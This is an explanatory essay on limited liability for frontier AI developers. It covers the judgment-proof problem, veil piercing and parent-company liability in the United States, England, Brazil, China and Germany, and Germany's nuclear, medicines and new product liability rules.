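# Limited liability and AI developers: who pays when AI causes harm

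## What limited liability protects and what it does not

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners do not have to pay its debts beyond what they invested. Someone who buys a share for $10 can lose only that $10. If the company collapses owing billions to banks or to people it has injured, the share becomes worthless, but the creditors cannot take the shareholder's house. Most large businesses operate under some version of this rule, including frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

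Limited liability builds on the idea that a company is a legal person, separate from its owners, with its own property, contracts and debts. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, stockholders do not owe the corporation's debts unless its founding certificate provides otherwise or their own conduct makes them liable. An owner can be another company. Open Casebook's *Limited Liability* (2024), a law-school text, gives the example of a bicycle business that moves its rocket-powered bikes into a separate subsidiary. A disaster with the rockets would then destroy the subsidiary but not the parent. Courts sometimes make owners pay their company's debts anyway, which lawyers call veil piercing, but they treat it as an exception.

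### What injured people can still claim

Most claims for accidental harm are tort claims. A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim damages. A negligence claimant must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability requires the defendant to pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Product liability is a maker's or seller's liability for harm caused by a defective product.

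These rules determine whether the company owes anything. If it does, limited liability matters only when the company owes more than it has. Much public argument about AI and "limited liability" is about something else, and four things are easy to confuse with it.

Limited liability does not reduce the company's own liability, and this is the most common source of confusion. If a court orders a developer with $100 billion in assets and no other debts to pay $60 billion, the developer owes the full amount and has to sell data centres if it runs out of cash. Its shareholders lose money as the share price falls, and limited liability saves them nothing. If the court instead awarded $150 billion, the victims would collect only $100 billion, because limited liability protects the shareholders from having to pay the other $50 billion. The company's liability is also broad. An American company is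 liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, as well as for defects in its products, as Glynn (2004) explains in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*.

A legislature can reduce what a company itself owes to the people it harms. It might cap damages at, say, $1 billion per accident, or enact a liability shield, which frees a company from some of its liability, often on condition that it meets safety rules. Victims then receive less than their full losses even when the company could easily pay. Abolishing limited liability would not help them, because the owners would be liable only for the reduced amount.

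Contract terms can similarly limit what customers can recover. A business that buys access to an AI model may agree to claim no more than it paid in fees over the past year. Such a term does not ordinarily bind a stranger harmed by the model's output, because the stranger never agreed to it.

A person who commits a tort on the company's behalf is personally liable for it, alongside the company, and the victim can pursue either for the full amount. The Texas Supreme Court confirmed this in 2024 in *Keyes v. Weller*, a fraud case in which the trial court had relied on a statute protecting corporate owners to rule for the defendants. "Individuals are personally liable for torts they commit as corporate agents," the court held, according to Jackson Walker's *Texas Supreme Court Reaffirms Personal Liability for Corporate Officers and Directors*. Limited liability therefore does not protect an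 owner who also runs the business from liability for their own wrongs. Directors and managers do not, however, owe damages merely because they hold office while a colleague commits a tort. Delaware also lets companies waive some claims against directors and officers, but the Delaware Code confines the waiver to claims by the company itself or its stockholders, so it gives a director no defence against an injured outsider.

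### When and why legislatures adopted it

Limited liability is younger than the business corporation. Harris (2020), in *A new understanding of the history of limited liability*, traced its history across four centuries and found no separate concept of it before about 1800. The English and Dutch East India companies had thousands of shareholders and an active share market without it. At first they raised almost all their money from shareholders, and their creditors had no procedure for winding up an insolvent company, so the question of who should cover a shortfall hardly came up.

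In 1811 New York became the first jurisdiction to let businesses incorporate under a general law, without a special charter, though the law covered only manufacturers. If a company dissolved with unpaid debts, its shareholders were responsible "to the extent of their respective shares of stock". The courts eventually read this as double liability, so a shareholder who had invested $1,000 could lose it and owe another $1,000. Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law* (2026) that the legislature was practising industrial policy. The eligible industries made textiles, glass, metal and paints, which Americans had mainly imported from England until the trade disputes before the War of 1812. Bainbridge also cites the view that legislators wanted to open investment to people less wealthy than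 John Jacob Astor.

In 1854, British law made anyone who shared in a trading concern's profits liable for all of its debts. In June of that year, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament, a member moved that the Commons declare this unsatisfactory, and the Limited Liability Act followed in August 1855. Its supporters wanted to remove restrictions on investment, and they argued that the old law kept small savers from pooling their money. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Limited Liability Bill*, one opponent answered that the bill would mislead working people and small investors instead of serving them. The Act made limited liability optional. Founders could collect only part of a share's face value at first, and shareholders remained liable for the rest. Harris found that as late as 1897, companies in a British sample had collected an average of 70 per cent of face value. Full limited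 liability became the general rule only in the twentieth century.

California adopted limited liability later than any other American state. From 1849 it had pro rata liability, under which an owner of 1 per cent of a company's stock could owe 1 per cent of each of its debts, and creditors did not have to pursue the company first. Voters approved constitutional amendments in 1928 and 1930, and a new corporate code completed the switch in August 1931. *Limited Liability in California* (Weinstein 2000) reports that the State Bar committee that drafted the code complained that the old rule put off outside investors, ruled out modern financing structures and drove businesses to incorporate in other states. The last complaint looks weak, because courts had settled by 1914 that incorporating in another state did not free shareholders from debts on business done in California. Investors also seem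 not to have cared much about the change, since *Limited Liability in California 1928–31* (Weinstein 2005) reports that it had no detectable effect on shareholder wealth.

That result is weak evidence about catastrophic accidents. Weinstein found no mention of tort in the Californian debate, and mass claims large enough to bankrupt a big company were practically unknown at the time. The earlier history is weak evidence too, because Glynn notes that the first advocates of limited liability were thinking about creditors with contracts. A bank that lends to a company can charge more interest for the risk or ask the owners for a personal guarantee, but someone the company injures by accident can do neither. Modern statutes nonetheless treat the two alike. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* (2023), which covers a newer type of company, protects owners from the company's debts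 "whether arising in contract, tort or otherwise".

### The judgment-proof problem

Damages compensate victims, but they are also supposed to make companies careful. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to spend money on preventing it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that this incentive can weaken when the defendant is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. They lose everything either way, so the other $70,000 has no influence on how careful they are.

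In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* is the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But if the injurer's assets, *y*, are smaller than *L*, an injurer who is strictly liable and cares only about expected costs minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. The injurer ignores damages above *y* because it cannot pay them, so it takes too little care, or none if *y* is small enough.

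A hypothetical company has $100 billion in assets and runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. It could halve that risk for $200 million a year. The example assumes strict liability, no insurance and a company that considers only expected costs.

| | Most that victims could collect | Expected yearly cost without the measure | Expected yearly cost with it | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
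| Society as a whole | – | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Company alone | $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Company plus $500 billion of owners' wealth | $600 billion | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million |

The measure costs $200 million and saves society $500 million. The company itself would save only $50 million, so it does not buy the measure. If courts could also reach $500 billion of the owners' wealth, the company and its owners together would save $300 million, and owners with a say would want the company to buy it. The saving equals the cost when courts can reach $400 billion between them.

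A negligence rule lowers the amount a company must have at stake before it would buy the measure. Suppose a court would find that reasonable care required the measure. A company that adopted it would then owe nothing after an accident, so adopting it would remove the company's whole expected liability instead of half. The company would buy it once it had more than $200 billion at stake. Shavell proves more generally that under negligence, injurers begin to take proper care while their assets are still smaller than the harm they might cause. But the company in the example has only $100 billion, so it would skip the measure under either rule. The result also depends on courts being able to tell what reasonable care was, which is difficult with a new technology.

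The problem affects whether a company engages in a risky activity at all, as well as how much care it takes. Suppose the activity is worth $500 million a year before any accident costs. Even with the safety measure in place, it costs society $700 million a year, of which $200 million is for the measure and $500 million is expected harm, so the company ought to stop. Without the measure, though, the company expects to pay only $100 million in damages, so it carries on. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

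Friedman (2025) applies this reasoning to AI in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, arguing that developers' liability effectively stops at their ability to pay, which leaves them with too little reason to be careful and their victims with too little compensation. The argument holds if a developer could cause harm greater than its assets, but limited liability is only one reason why victims cannot recover more than the company's own wealth.

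Shavell's example of a person with $30,000 shows why. That person has no company and no limited liability, but is still judgment-proof because $30,000 does not cover $100,000 of harm. The same is true in the worked example. With $600 billion within reach, victims of the $1 trillion accident would still go $400 billion short, and the company would still turn down a measure that halved the risk for $400 million a year, though society would gain from it. Ending limited liability would raise the most that victims could recover to the combined wealth of the company and its owners, or to whatever part of that wealth courts could collect. No rule about owners can raise it further. Making owners pay is therefore only one of the remedies that Shavell considers. Others include compulsory insurance and direct regulation of safety, which do not depend on how rich the owners are.

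## When courts make owners pay: the United States, England, Brazil and China

The United States, England, Brazil and China all protect owners from their company's debts, and all let courts lift that protection in some cases. They differ over how badly an owner must have behaved. English courts require proof of deliberate evasion, while in some kinds of claim Brazilian courts require only that the company cannot pay.

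The kind of owner matters as much as the country. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company, so victims would turn to Alphabet if DeepMind could not pay them in full. An independent developer is instead owned by founders, employees and investment funds, most of whom have no say in how the company tests its models.

### The United States

American company statutes protect controlling and passive shareholders alike, in listed companies as well as family firms, as Glynn points out. New York makes a partial exception for wages. After the newspaper *The New York Compass* failed in 1952, 15 of its more than 2,300 shareholders had to cover severance and holiday pay, and some of them owned a single share, as Pargendler and Pasqualeto recount in *Overcoming Corporate Separateness* (2026). New York has since limited this duty to the ten largest shareholders of unlisted companies.

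Judges created the wider exception, veil piercing, and its details vary by state. Most courts ask whether the owner and the company mixed their money, staff and records so thoroughly that they were not really separate, and whether respecting the separation would sanction a fraud or promote an injustice. An unpaid judgment is not an injustice by itself. In *Sea-Land Services v. Pepper Source* (1991), a federal appeals court reasoned that every claimant who tries to pierce the veil has an unpaid judgment, so treating that as enough would make the second question pointless.

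The best-known case about thinly funded companies is *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which New York's highest court decided in 1966. A taxi hit John Walkovszky. The company that owned it had two cabs and carried the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. William Carlton allegedly controlled ten such companies and ran them as one fleet. Walkovszky argued that Carlton had split up the business to keep money away from accident victims, and one of the dissenting judges agreed. The majority held that the complaint did not justify making Carlton pay. It said that splitting a business into small companies was lawful, and that if $10,000 of insurance was too little, the legislature should raise the minimum. To hold Carlton liable, Walkovszky needed to show that Carlton had treated the companies' money as his own.

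An AI group could use the same structure by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with little money and no insurance. Under *Walkovszky*, underfunding alone would not make the parent liable. Some other states, including California, give underfunding more weight, but claimants there usually still need further evidence of abuse.

#### How often courts pierce the veil

Robert Thompson's 1991 count of American decisions covered 1,583 reported cases up to 1985. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen call it "groundbreaking" in *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (2015).

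| Cases in Thompson's count | Number | Share in which the court pierced |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,583 | 40% |
| Contract claims | 779 | 42% |
| Tort claims | 226 | 31% |
| Company with one individual shareholder | 276 | 50% |
| Subsidiary with a parent company as the target | 386 | 37% |
| Company with public shareholders | 9 | 0% |

Most disputes settle or never start, and courts do not report every decision, so the 40 per cent is not a typical unpaid victim's chance of making the owners pay. The figure for public companies rests on only nine cases, which itself suggests that lawyers seldom think such a claim worth bringing.

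Later counts found lower rates. John Matheson, another law professor, examined 929 cases from 1990 to 2008 and found that courts pierced the corporate veil in about 32 per cent. A separate count of 360 attempts to reach a parent company found a rate of about 21 per cent. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen pooled the studies done since Thompson's and found no significant downward trend, so courts do not seem to be steadily abandoning the doctrine.

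Thompson's result on torts surprised lawyers, who had expected courts to do more for accident victims than for lenders. Part of the explanation is that courts often pierce because someone deceived the claimant. They pierced in 94 per cent of the 169 cases in which they found that this had happened, and companies rarely make promises to accident victims before the accident. But contract claimants still did better after Thompson removed those cases. The finding may also depend on how researchers classify fraud. When other researchers separated out fraud claims in a larger sample of 2,908 cases, tort claimants did slightly better than contract claimants. Neither result suggests that American courts give accident victims much of an advantage.

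Courts pierced the corporate veil in 9 of the 12 tort cases in which they mentioned thin funding, but those were only 12 of 226 cases. Piercing is also less arbitrary than its critics claim. In about three-quarters of more than 300 recent decisions against owners, the court could rationally have found that the owner had deceived creditors or stripped assets out of the company. Neither ground would apply to a developer that keeps proper accounts and loses everything in an honest accident.

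Delaware incorporation makes these claims harder to win. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are Delaware corporations, and courts often apply the law of the state of incorporation. Delaware judges generally require fraud or something close to it. Thompson found eleven reported cases under Delaware law, and the claimant lost all of them.

#### When the parent is itself the wrongdoer

A parent company can also be liable for its own actions, in which case the claimant does not need to pierce the veil. The US Supreme Court set out this distinction in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), where the federal government wanted a parent company to pay for cleaning up a polluted chemical plant in Michigan that its subsidiary had owned. The pollution statute made anyone who "operated" the plant liable for the cost. The court held unanimously that owning and supervising the subsidiary did not make the parent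 an operator. The parent would be an operator only if it had managed the plant's own operations, particularly those involving waste or environmental compliance.

Two details of the ruling would matter to an AI group. Many executives hold posts in both parent and subsidiary, and the court presumed that they act for the subsidiary when they make decisions about it. But the court sent the case back for more fact-finding because one of the parent's managers, who held no post at the subsidiary, had played a prominent part in the plant's environmental affairs.

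*Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute, so it does not bind a court hearing an ordinary tort claim about AI, but state tort law can produce a similar result. *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007) arose from a fatal refinery fire. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent company could be liable if it had overridden its subsidiary's judgment and directed the subsidiary's spending in a way that foreseeably caused injury. Setting a tight budget was not enough.

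If a parent's own safety staff choose the tests for a subsidiary's model and approve its release, victims could sue the parent for negligence in that work. If the parent only appointed the board and reviewed the accounts, the claim would probably fail. A founder who personally committed the wrong would be liable in any case, as *Keyes v. Weller* confirmed, but investors who only held shares would almost certainly pay nothing.

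Parent companies sometimes pay more than the law would make them. Exxon did not invoke limited liability after its subsidiary's tanker, the *Exxon Valdez*, spilled oil off Alaska, and Pargendler suggests in *Deprogramming Corporations* (2026) that public pressure deterred it. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a BP subsidiary at first argued that it had limited ability to pay a civil penalty, but the eventual $20.8 billion settlement came with guarantees from its parents. A prominent technology company might well feel the same pressure. Exxon and BP could afford to pay, though, so their conduct is poor evidence of what a parent would do if the bill threatened its survival.

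### England

English law has protected even a company's dominant owner since *Salomon v A Salomon & Co* (1897). Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer, sold his business to a new company in which he held 20,001 shares and his wife and five children held one each. When the company failed, the liquidator argued that it was a sham and that Salomon should cover its debts. The House of Lords disagreed, holding that the company was a separate person from its shareholders, however few they were.

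*Adams v Cape Industries* (1990) extended this reasoning to a corporate group and to tort victims. Cape, an English company, mined asbestos in South Africa and sold it in America through subsidiaries. Workers at a Texas factory fell ill, won a judgment against Cape in an American court, and asked the English courts to enforce it. The Court of Appeal refused because the subsidiaries' presence in America did not count as Cape's own. The judges accepted that Cape had arranged its group so that other companies would bear liability for future American claims, but held that company law allowed this.

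The UK Supreme Court narrowed piercing further in *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), a divorce case about houses that belonged to the husband's companies. Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, confined piercing to owners who already have a legal obligation and deliberately use a company to evade it. The wife won the houses without piercing, because the companies held them in trust for her husband. The requirement that the obligation already exist is the important one for accident victims, because a parent that sets up an AI subsidiary years before any accident is limiting a future liability, which *Adams* permits.

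#### Suing the parent for its own negligence

English claimants therefore usually argue that the parent itself owed them a duty of care. David Chandler worked for a Cape subsidiary around 1960 and developed asbestosis decades later. The subsidiary no longer existed by then, so he sued Cape. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour without piercing the corporate veil. It found that Cape owed him a duty of care because it was in the same business as the subsidiary, knew more about the dangers of asbestos, knew that the factory was unsafe, and should have foreseen that the subsidiary and its workers would rely on it to use that knowledge.

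The Supreme Court took a broader approach in *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), a claim by about 1,800 Zambian villagers over pollution from a copper mine. It held that ordinary negligence law applies to parent companies, without a special test. Whether a parent owes a duty of care depends on how far it took over, supervised or advised on the activity that caused the harm. A parent may also take on a duty by publicly claiming to supervise that activity, even if it does not. The court decided only that the villagers had an arguable case and could bring it in England, not whether Vedanta had been negligent.

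This route fits some AI groups well. A parent that announces a safety policy for all its subsidiaries, and has a central team review their models, gives claimants the kind of evidence that mattered in *Vedanta*. Claimants would still have to prove that the review was careless and that it caused their loss. English courts are much more willing to impose a duty for physical injury than for purely financial loss, so victims of an AI-enabled power failure might recover for injuries but not for lost business. A fund that had only invested in the group would not be liable to them.

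The English and American rules both discourage parent companies from involving themselves in a subsidiary's safety work, because doing so creates legal risk that they could usually avoid by staying away. *Vedanta* reduces the problem by holding parents to their public claims, but a parent can avoid this too by not making any.

In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled against the mining company BHP over the 2015 collapse of a dam near Mariana, Brazil, which killed 19 people. Samarco, a joint venture owned by BHP and the Brazilian company Vale, operated the dam. The court applied Brazilian law because the harm happened there, though news reports often grouped the ruling with *Vedanta*. The court held BHP strictly liable as a polluter, under a statute that covers those indirectly responsible for a polluting activity, and also liable for its own fault. BHP said it would appeal. The case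 is evidence that English courts will hear large claims against a parent company, but it is little evidence of how they would decide one under English law.

### Brazil

Under Brazil's general rule, shareholders do not owe the company's debts unless someone has abused the company by using it for an improper purpose or mixing its assets with their own. But Brazilian statutes contain so many exceptions that Pargendler (2019) concludes the law "has greatly reduced" the scope of limited liability.

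The most important exception for accident victims is in Brazil's Consumer Protection Code of 1990, which allows a court to disregard the company whenever its separate personality is "in any way, an obstacle to compensation". The claimant need not prove fraud or abuse. A 1998 environmental statute contains a similar rule for damage to the environment. In practice, the company's inability to pay can be enough. Brazil Counsel's *The Thinly Veiled Truth About Limited Liability in Brazil*, a law firm publication, criticizes courts for often pursuing shareholders simply because the company lacked assets.

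In 2003, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice applied the consumer rule to a 1996 gas explosion that had killed about 40 people at a shopping centre in Osasco, near São Paulo. The court held that the owners and managers, rather than the victims, should bear the ordinary risks of the business, even if they had run it properly. More recently, it has held that the rule does not apply to a part-owner who takes no part in management.

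The code also treats bystanders injured by a defective product or service as consumers. A person hurt by someone else's use of an AI system could invoke the code if a court classed the system as a defective product or service. They would have a serious claim against a parent or founder who ran the developer, and a much weaker one against a passive investor. No other country discussed here gives accident victims such a direct way to claim against a company's owners.

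#### Group liability for workers

Labour law goes further, but only for workers. Since 1937, a Brazilian parent has been jointly liable for what its subsidiaries owe their workers, so a worker can claim the full amount from either. Pargendler and Pasqualeto trace the rule to resentment of foreign companies. Its sponsors complained that one foreign firm controlled more than forty Brazilian corporations and could move employees between them, so that nobody stayed at one long enough to earn job security. A 2017 reform extended liability to sister companies, though common ownership alone does not make two companies part of the same group.

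The courts often use the rule. Pargendler and Pasqualeto found that 5,744 decisions of Brazil's highest labour court mentioned an "economic group" in 2024, about 4 per cent of its output. Many dealt with procedure, and in several the court found no group, so the figure does not measure how often parent companies pay. In one 2024 case, a regional court held the foreign companies that controlled Uber's Brazilian subsidiary jointly liable to a worker.

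The Supreme Court applied the idea well beyond labour law the same year. When the social network X refused to block accounts and did not pay the resulting fines, Justice Alexandre de Moraes froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, a satellite internet business. Elon Musk controlled both companies, but Starlink was in a different industry and had different shareholders. A five-judge panel unanimously upheld the order, and X eventually complied and paid. The case is a weak precedent for tort victims because it concerned defiance of court orders, not compensation for an accident. It is still relevant to AI founders who have several companies.

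It also shows the practical limit of Brazilian law. The order worked because Starlink had assets in Brazil. A victim who won a judgment in Brazil against an AI developer's American owners might have to ask an American court to enforce it, and courts do not always enforce foreign judgments against a parent, as *Adams v Cape* shows.

Pargendler and Pasqualeto studied statutes and court decisions, and did not measure whether group liability has made workers better off or deterred investors. They say it may be no better for workers than alternatives such as wage guarantee funds. Their evidence does show that a large economy has kept a major exception to limited liability for almost ninety years, and that its courts apply it. This counts against the view that any such exception is unworkable, but the economic cost remains unknown.

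Brazil's approach is unusual, but Pargendler and Pasqualeto report in *Global South Innovation in Group Law* (2026) that Portugal adopted a comparable labour rule in 2009, and that Angola, Mozambique and Cabo Verde make parents broadly liable for all their subsidiaries' obligations. Germany and the United Kingdom have mostly kept limited liability, even against workers' claims. Pargendler suggests that one reason for the pattern is that when a foreign company's subsidiary damages the environment, limited liability tends to enrich investors in rich countries at the expense of victims in poorer ones. Frontier AI could create a similar divide between owners and victims, since most leading developers are American and their models are used nearly everywhere.

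### China

Under China's Company Law, shareholders of an ordinary limited company are liable up to the capital they have promised to contribute, including any part they have not yet paid. But under Article 23 of the revised law, in force since July 2024, a shareholder who seriously harms creditors by abusing the company's separate status to evade debts becomes jointly liable for those debts. If the shareholder uses several companies under their control to do this, each company is liable for the debts of the others. Chinese courts had already held sister companies liable in some cases, but the previous statute did not provide for it.

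Article 23 also reverses the burden of proof for companies with a single shareholder, who must prove that the company's property is separate from their own or pay its debts. A parent that wholly owns its AI subsidiary would need accounts that show this separation, and usually audits, to keep its limited liability. In America or England, the claimant would have to find evidence that the assets were mixed, generally without having seen the company's accounts beforehand.

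Underfunding a company may also count as abuse. In guidance issued in 2019, the Supreme People's Court listed capital plainly out of proportion to the risks of the business, alongside mixed assets and excessive control, but told judges to be cautious and to look for other signs of abuse. A Chinese court could therefore consider a tiny budget for a dangerous model, but would probably want other evidence of abuse. The law gives accident victims no special position among creditors, and they would have little chance of making a parent company pay under Article 23 if it kept separate accounts and funded its subsidiary sensibly.

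Victims might have a stronger claim against a founder who manages the company. Article 191 of the revised law makes directors and senior managers liable to outsiders they harm in the course of their duties, if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This liability depends on their conduct as managers, so it would apply even if they owned no shares.

### The four countries compared

| | Basic rule | When owners pay | Position of tort victims |
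|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Shareholders do not owe the company's debts | Owner and company were not really separate, and there was fraud or injustice; or the parent itself committed the wrong | No special treatment; shareholders of listed companies are out of reach in practice |
| England | Same | Owner used a company to evade an existing obligation; or the parent breached its own duty of care | Piercing is very unlikely; a negligence claim is possible against a parent involved in the harmful activity |
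| Brazil | Same, with wide exceptions | Abuse of the company; in consumer and environmental claims, inability to pay can be enough; parents also owe subsidiaries' workers | Strongest of the four, mainly against owners who manage the company |
| China | Shareholders owe no more than the capital they promised | Abuse that seriously harms creditors; or a sole shareholder cannot prove that assets were separate | Same as other creditors; easier against a sole shareholder with poor accounts |

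## How German law limits and extends owners' liability

German law protects a company's owners from liability about as firmly as English law does. The courts make exceptions mainly for owners who have abused the company, and an honest accident does not count as abuse. Parliament went further for nuclear power by requiring parent companies to cover some of their subsidiaries' costs. For AI, it has instead made the developer itself easier to sue, under an act that takes effect on 9 December 2026 and does not change the owners' protection.

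### Company forms and their capital

The usual form of company in Germany is the GmbH, a private company whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Section 13(2) of the GmbH Act limits creditors' claims to "the company assets alone" (translation from *§ 13 Legal person; commercial company*). Owners' protection generally starts when the GmbH is entered in the commercial register, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Section 1(1) of the Stock Corporation Act contains the same rule for the AG, the form many large listed companies use.

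A GmbH needs at least €25,000 of share capital and an AG at least €50,000. Founders can start a small variant of the GmbH with €1, but it must then save a quarter of its yearly profit towards the normal minimum.

A company is liable with all its assets, not only these minimum sums. IHK Berlin, the city's chamber of commerce, gives the example of a GmbH founded with €25,000 that now has €100,000 in assets. Its creditors can claim all €100,000, but if it has lost everything on bad investments, they get nothing. The company doesn't have to keep the minimum in reserve for accidents. It may spend its capital on salaries or computing power, but the owners may not pay it back to themselves.

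Some German business forms keep at least one partner personally liable. A KG, or limited partnership, has at least one general partner who is liable for all its debts, while its limited partners risk only a fixed sum. A KGaA combines a general partner with ordinary shareholders, and its shares can trade on an exchange. Either form could in principle put an AI founder's personal wealth at risk if the founder is a general partner.

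The general partner can itself be a company. In a GmbH & Co. KG it is a GmbH, often with little more than the minimum capital. That GmbH has unlimited liability for the partnership's debts, but it can pay only what it has, and its owners have the usual limited liability. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, accepted the same arrangement for KGaAs in 1997. A law requiring AI developers to have a personally liable partner would therefore achieve little unless it also set a minimum level of assets for that partner.

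### When owners have to pay

An owner can become liable for the company's debts by mixing its money with their own and keeping such poor accounts that nobody can tell the two apart. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice limited this liability to owners with enough influence to be responsible for the confusion, so a passive investor in the same company stays protected.

The leading case on owners who strip a company of its assets is *Trihotel*, decided in July 2007. An owner who takes away what the company needs to pay its debts, and so causes or deepens its insolvency, is liable under section 826 of the Civil Code for intentionally causing harm in an immoral way. According to IHK's *Liability of the shareholders*, a chamber of commerce guide, it can be enough that the owner knew their actions would damage the company's assets, even if they didn't mean to hurt anyone.

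Creditors could previously sue such an owner directly. In *Trihotel*, the court gave the claim to the company instead, because the company's assets are a common fund for everyone it owes. Money that the owner pays back reaches the creditors in proportion to their claims. If each creditor could sue alone, the fastest might recover everything and leave nothing for the rest. The change also brought the rule into line with an older one, under which owners who wrongly receive part of the share capital must return it to the company.

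An accident victim therefore has to rely on the insolvency administrator to bring the claim, and shares the proceeds with banks and suppliers. If the company is too poor to fund insolvency proceedings, the victim must win a judgment against it and then seize its claim against the owner. The owner owes compensation only for the damage that the stripping caused. An owner who drained €5 million from a company that later owes €50 million does not owe the other €45 million. Ordinary dividends that a healthy company paid years before an unexpected accident would not make the owner liable.

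In *Gamma* (2008), the court refused to extend *Trihotel*'s liability for taking money out of a company to owners who put too little in, though it left open whether extreme underfunding might itself be an immoral injury. A group that puts its riskiest AI model in a GmbH with €25,000 therefore probably doesn't make the parent liable by doing so.

#### Parents that have agreed to cover losses

German law has separate rules for corporate groups, and one of them can matter more to accident victims than any rule about abuse. A parent company may sign a control agreement, which lets it give the subsidiary binding instructions, or a profit transfer agreement, which gives it the subsidiary's profits. Under either agreement, section 302 of the Stock Corporation Act requires the parent to cover the subsidiary's annual losses while the agreement lasts. Courts apply the same rule to GmbHs.

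Under a profit transfer agreement, a parent company must cover its subsidiary's losses, including damages. If an AI subsidiary has to record a €50 million liability to injured people, its parent must make up the resulting deficit, even if the parent did nothing wrong. These agreements are common because German groups need them to offset one company's losses against another's profits for corporation tax. Many parents have in effect given up limited liability towards their subsidiaries in exchange for lower tax.

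But the parent chooses whether to sign an agreement, and a group worried about AI accidents could leave out its riskiest subsidiary. When an agreement ends, the parent must offer security to existing creditors but does not have to cover losses from later accidents. Without an agreement, a parent that makes an AG act against its own interests must compensate the AG for the disadvantage, but this does not help when the accident was unrelated to the parent's instructions.

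#### Managers

A GmbH's managing directors must act with "the diligence of a prudent businessperson", or they owe the company damages. They must prove that they were not to blame, according to *Civil liability of directors of a company*, a federal government guide. If a managing director released a model without obvious safety tests and the company had to pay victims, the company could claim its loss from that director. If the company were insolvent, the administrator would bring the claim, and the director's liability insurance might pay part of it.

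Victims have a harder time suing managers directly. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2012 that managers do not have to protect outsiders from financial loss merely because of their position. It has been stricter about physical harm. In 1989 it held that a managing director could be personally liable for damage to someone else's property because he was responsible for organising the business to prevent such damage. In a 1990 criminal case it upheld convictions of managers who had failed to recall a leather spray after customers reported breathing problems. An AI executive who keeps a model on the market despite reports of injuries would be at similar risk, whether or not they own shares.

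These rules about owners would seldom apply to today's largest developers. Under a 1954 treaty between Germany and the United States, German courts generally use the law of the state where an American company is incorporated to decide whether its shareholders owe its debts. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware. But German product liability law can apply to an American developer that sells to people in Germany.

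### Nuclear power, medicines and genetic engineering

The operator of a German nuclear plant is strictly liable for accidents, and unlike in the United States, there is no cap on the amount. It must also have up to €2.5 billion available to pay claims. Insurance covers roughly the first tenth, and Germany's nuclear energy groups promised each other that they would provide the rest. Beyond that promise, an operator's shareholders have the same protection as shareholders of any other company.

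Parliament made an exception for the cost of dismantling nuclear plants and dealing with their waste. In November 2014 the energy group E.ON announced it would move its nuclear, coal and gas plants into a separate company. A German company that splits off a business usually stays liable for that business's existing debts for only five years, while dismantling a reactor and storing its waste takes decades. A parent could also end its duty to cover a subsidiary's losses by terminating their agreement. The government feared that taxpayers would have to pay if the new company failed, and drafted a bill to keep parents liable. E.ON decided in September 2015 to keep its German reactors after all.

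The *Nachhaftungsgesetz*, or continuing liability act, took effect in June 2017. If a nuclear plant operator does not pay for dismantling its plants and packaging the waste, or for its share of a public fund for storing the waste, the companies that control it must. Restructuring the group does not end their liability. Operators paid about €24 billion into the fund that July, which left dismantling as the main cost still covered by the act.

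This is controller liability, a rule under which those who control a company pay what it cannot. It shows that Germany can write such a rule for one industry without abandoning limited liability elsewhere. AI would be a harder case because Germany had only a few nuclear operators, their parent companies were large and well known, and everyone knew the costs would arise and could estimate them. Even for nuclear operators, the act did not change the rules on compensation for accidents.

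In 1976, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, parliament made companies strictly liable, up to a cap, for certain injuries caused by the approved medicines they market. The companies must have insurance or a bank guarantee to cover this liability. Liability for genetic engineering is also strict and capped, and when a modified organism causes harm, courts presume that its modified traits were the cause.

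| | Cap on what the company owes | Compulsory cover | Do owners pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | None | Up to €2.5 billion | No, apart from the groups' own promise |
| Dismantling nuclear plants | None | None under the 2017 act | Controlling companies do |
| Medicines | €600,000 per person and €120 million per medicine, if paid as lump sums | Yes | No |
| Genetic engineering | €85 million | Planned in the act, with details left to a government regulation | No |
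| AI, under the new product liability act | None | None | No |

For medicines, the liability cap and compulsory cover work together, because insurers are more willing to cover a sum they know in advance. AI has neither a cap nor compulsory cover, so a rich developer could owe much more than a medicines company, while the victims of a poor developer have no insurer to claim from.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

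Germany's new Product Liability Act implements EU Directive 2024/2853, which requires all member states to modernise their product liability law. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, was due to vote on the act on 8 October 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release that week reported that it had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). As of 5 December, the act is not yet in force, but it will apply from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

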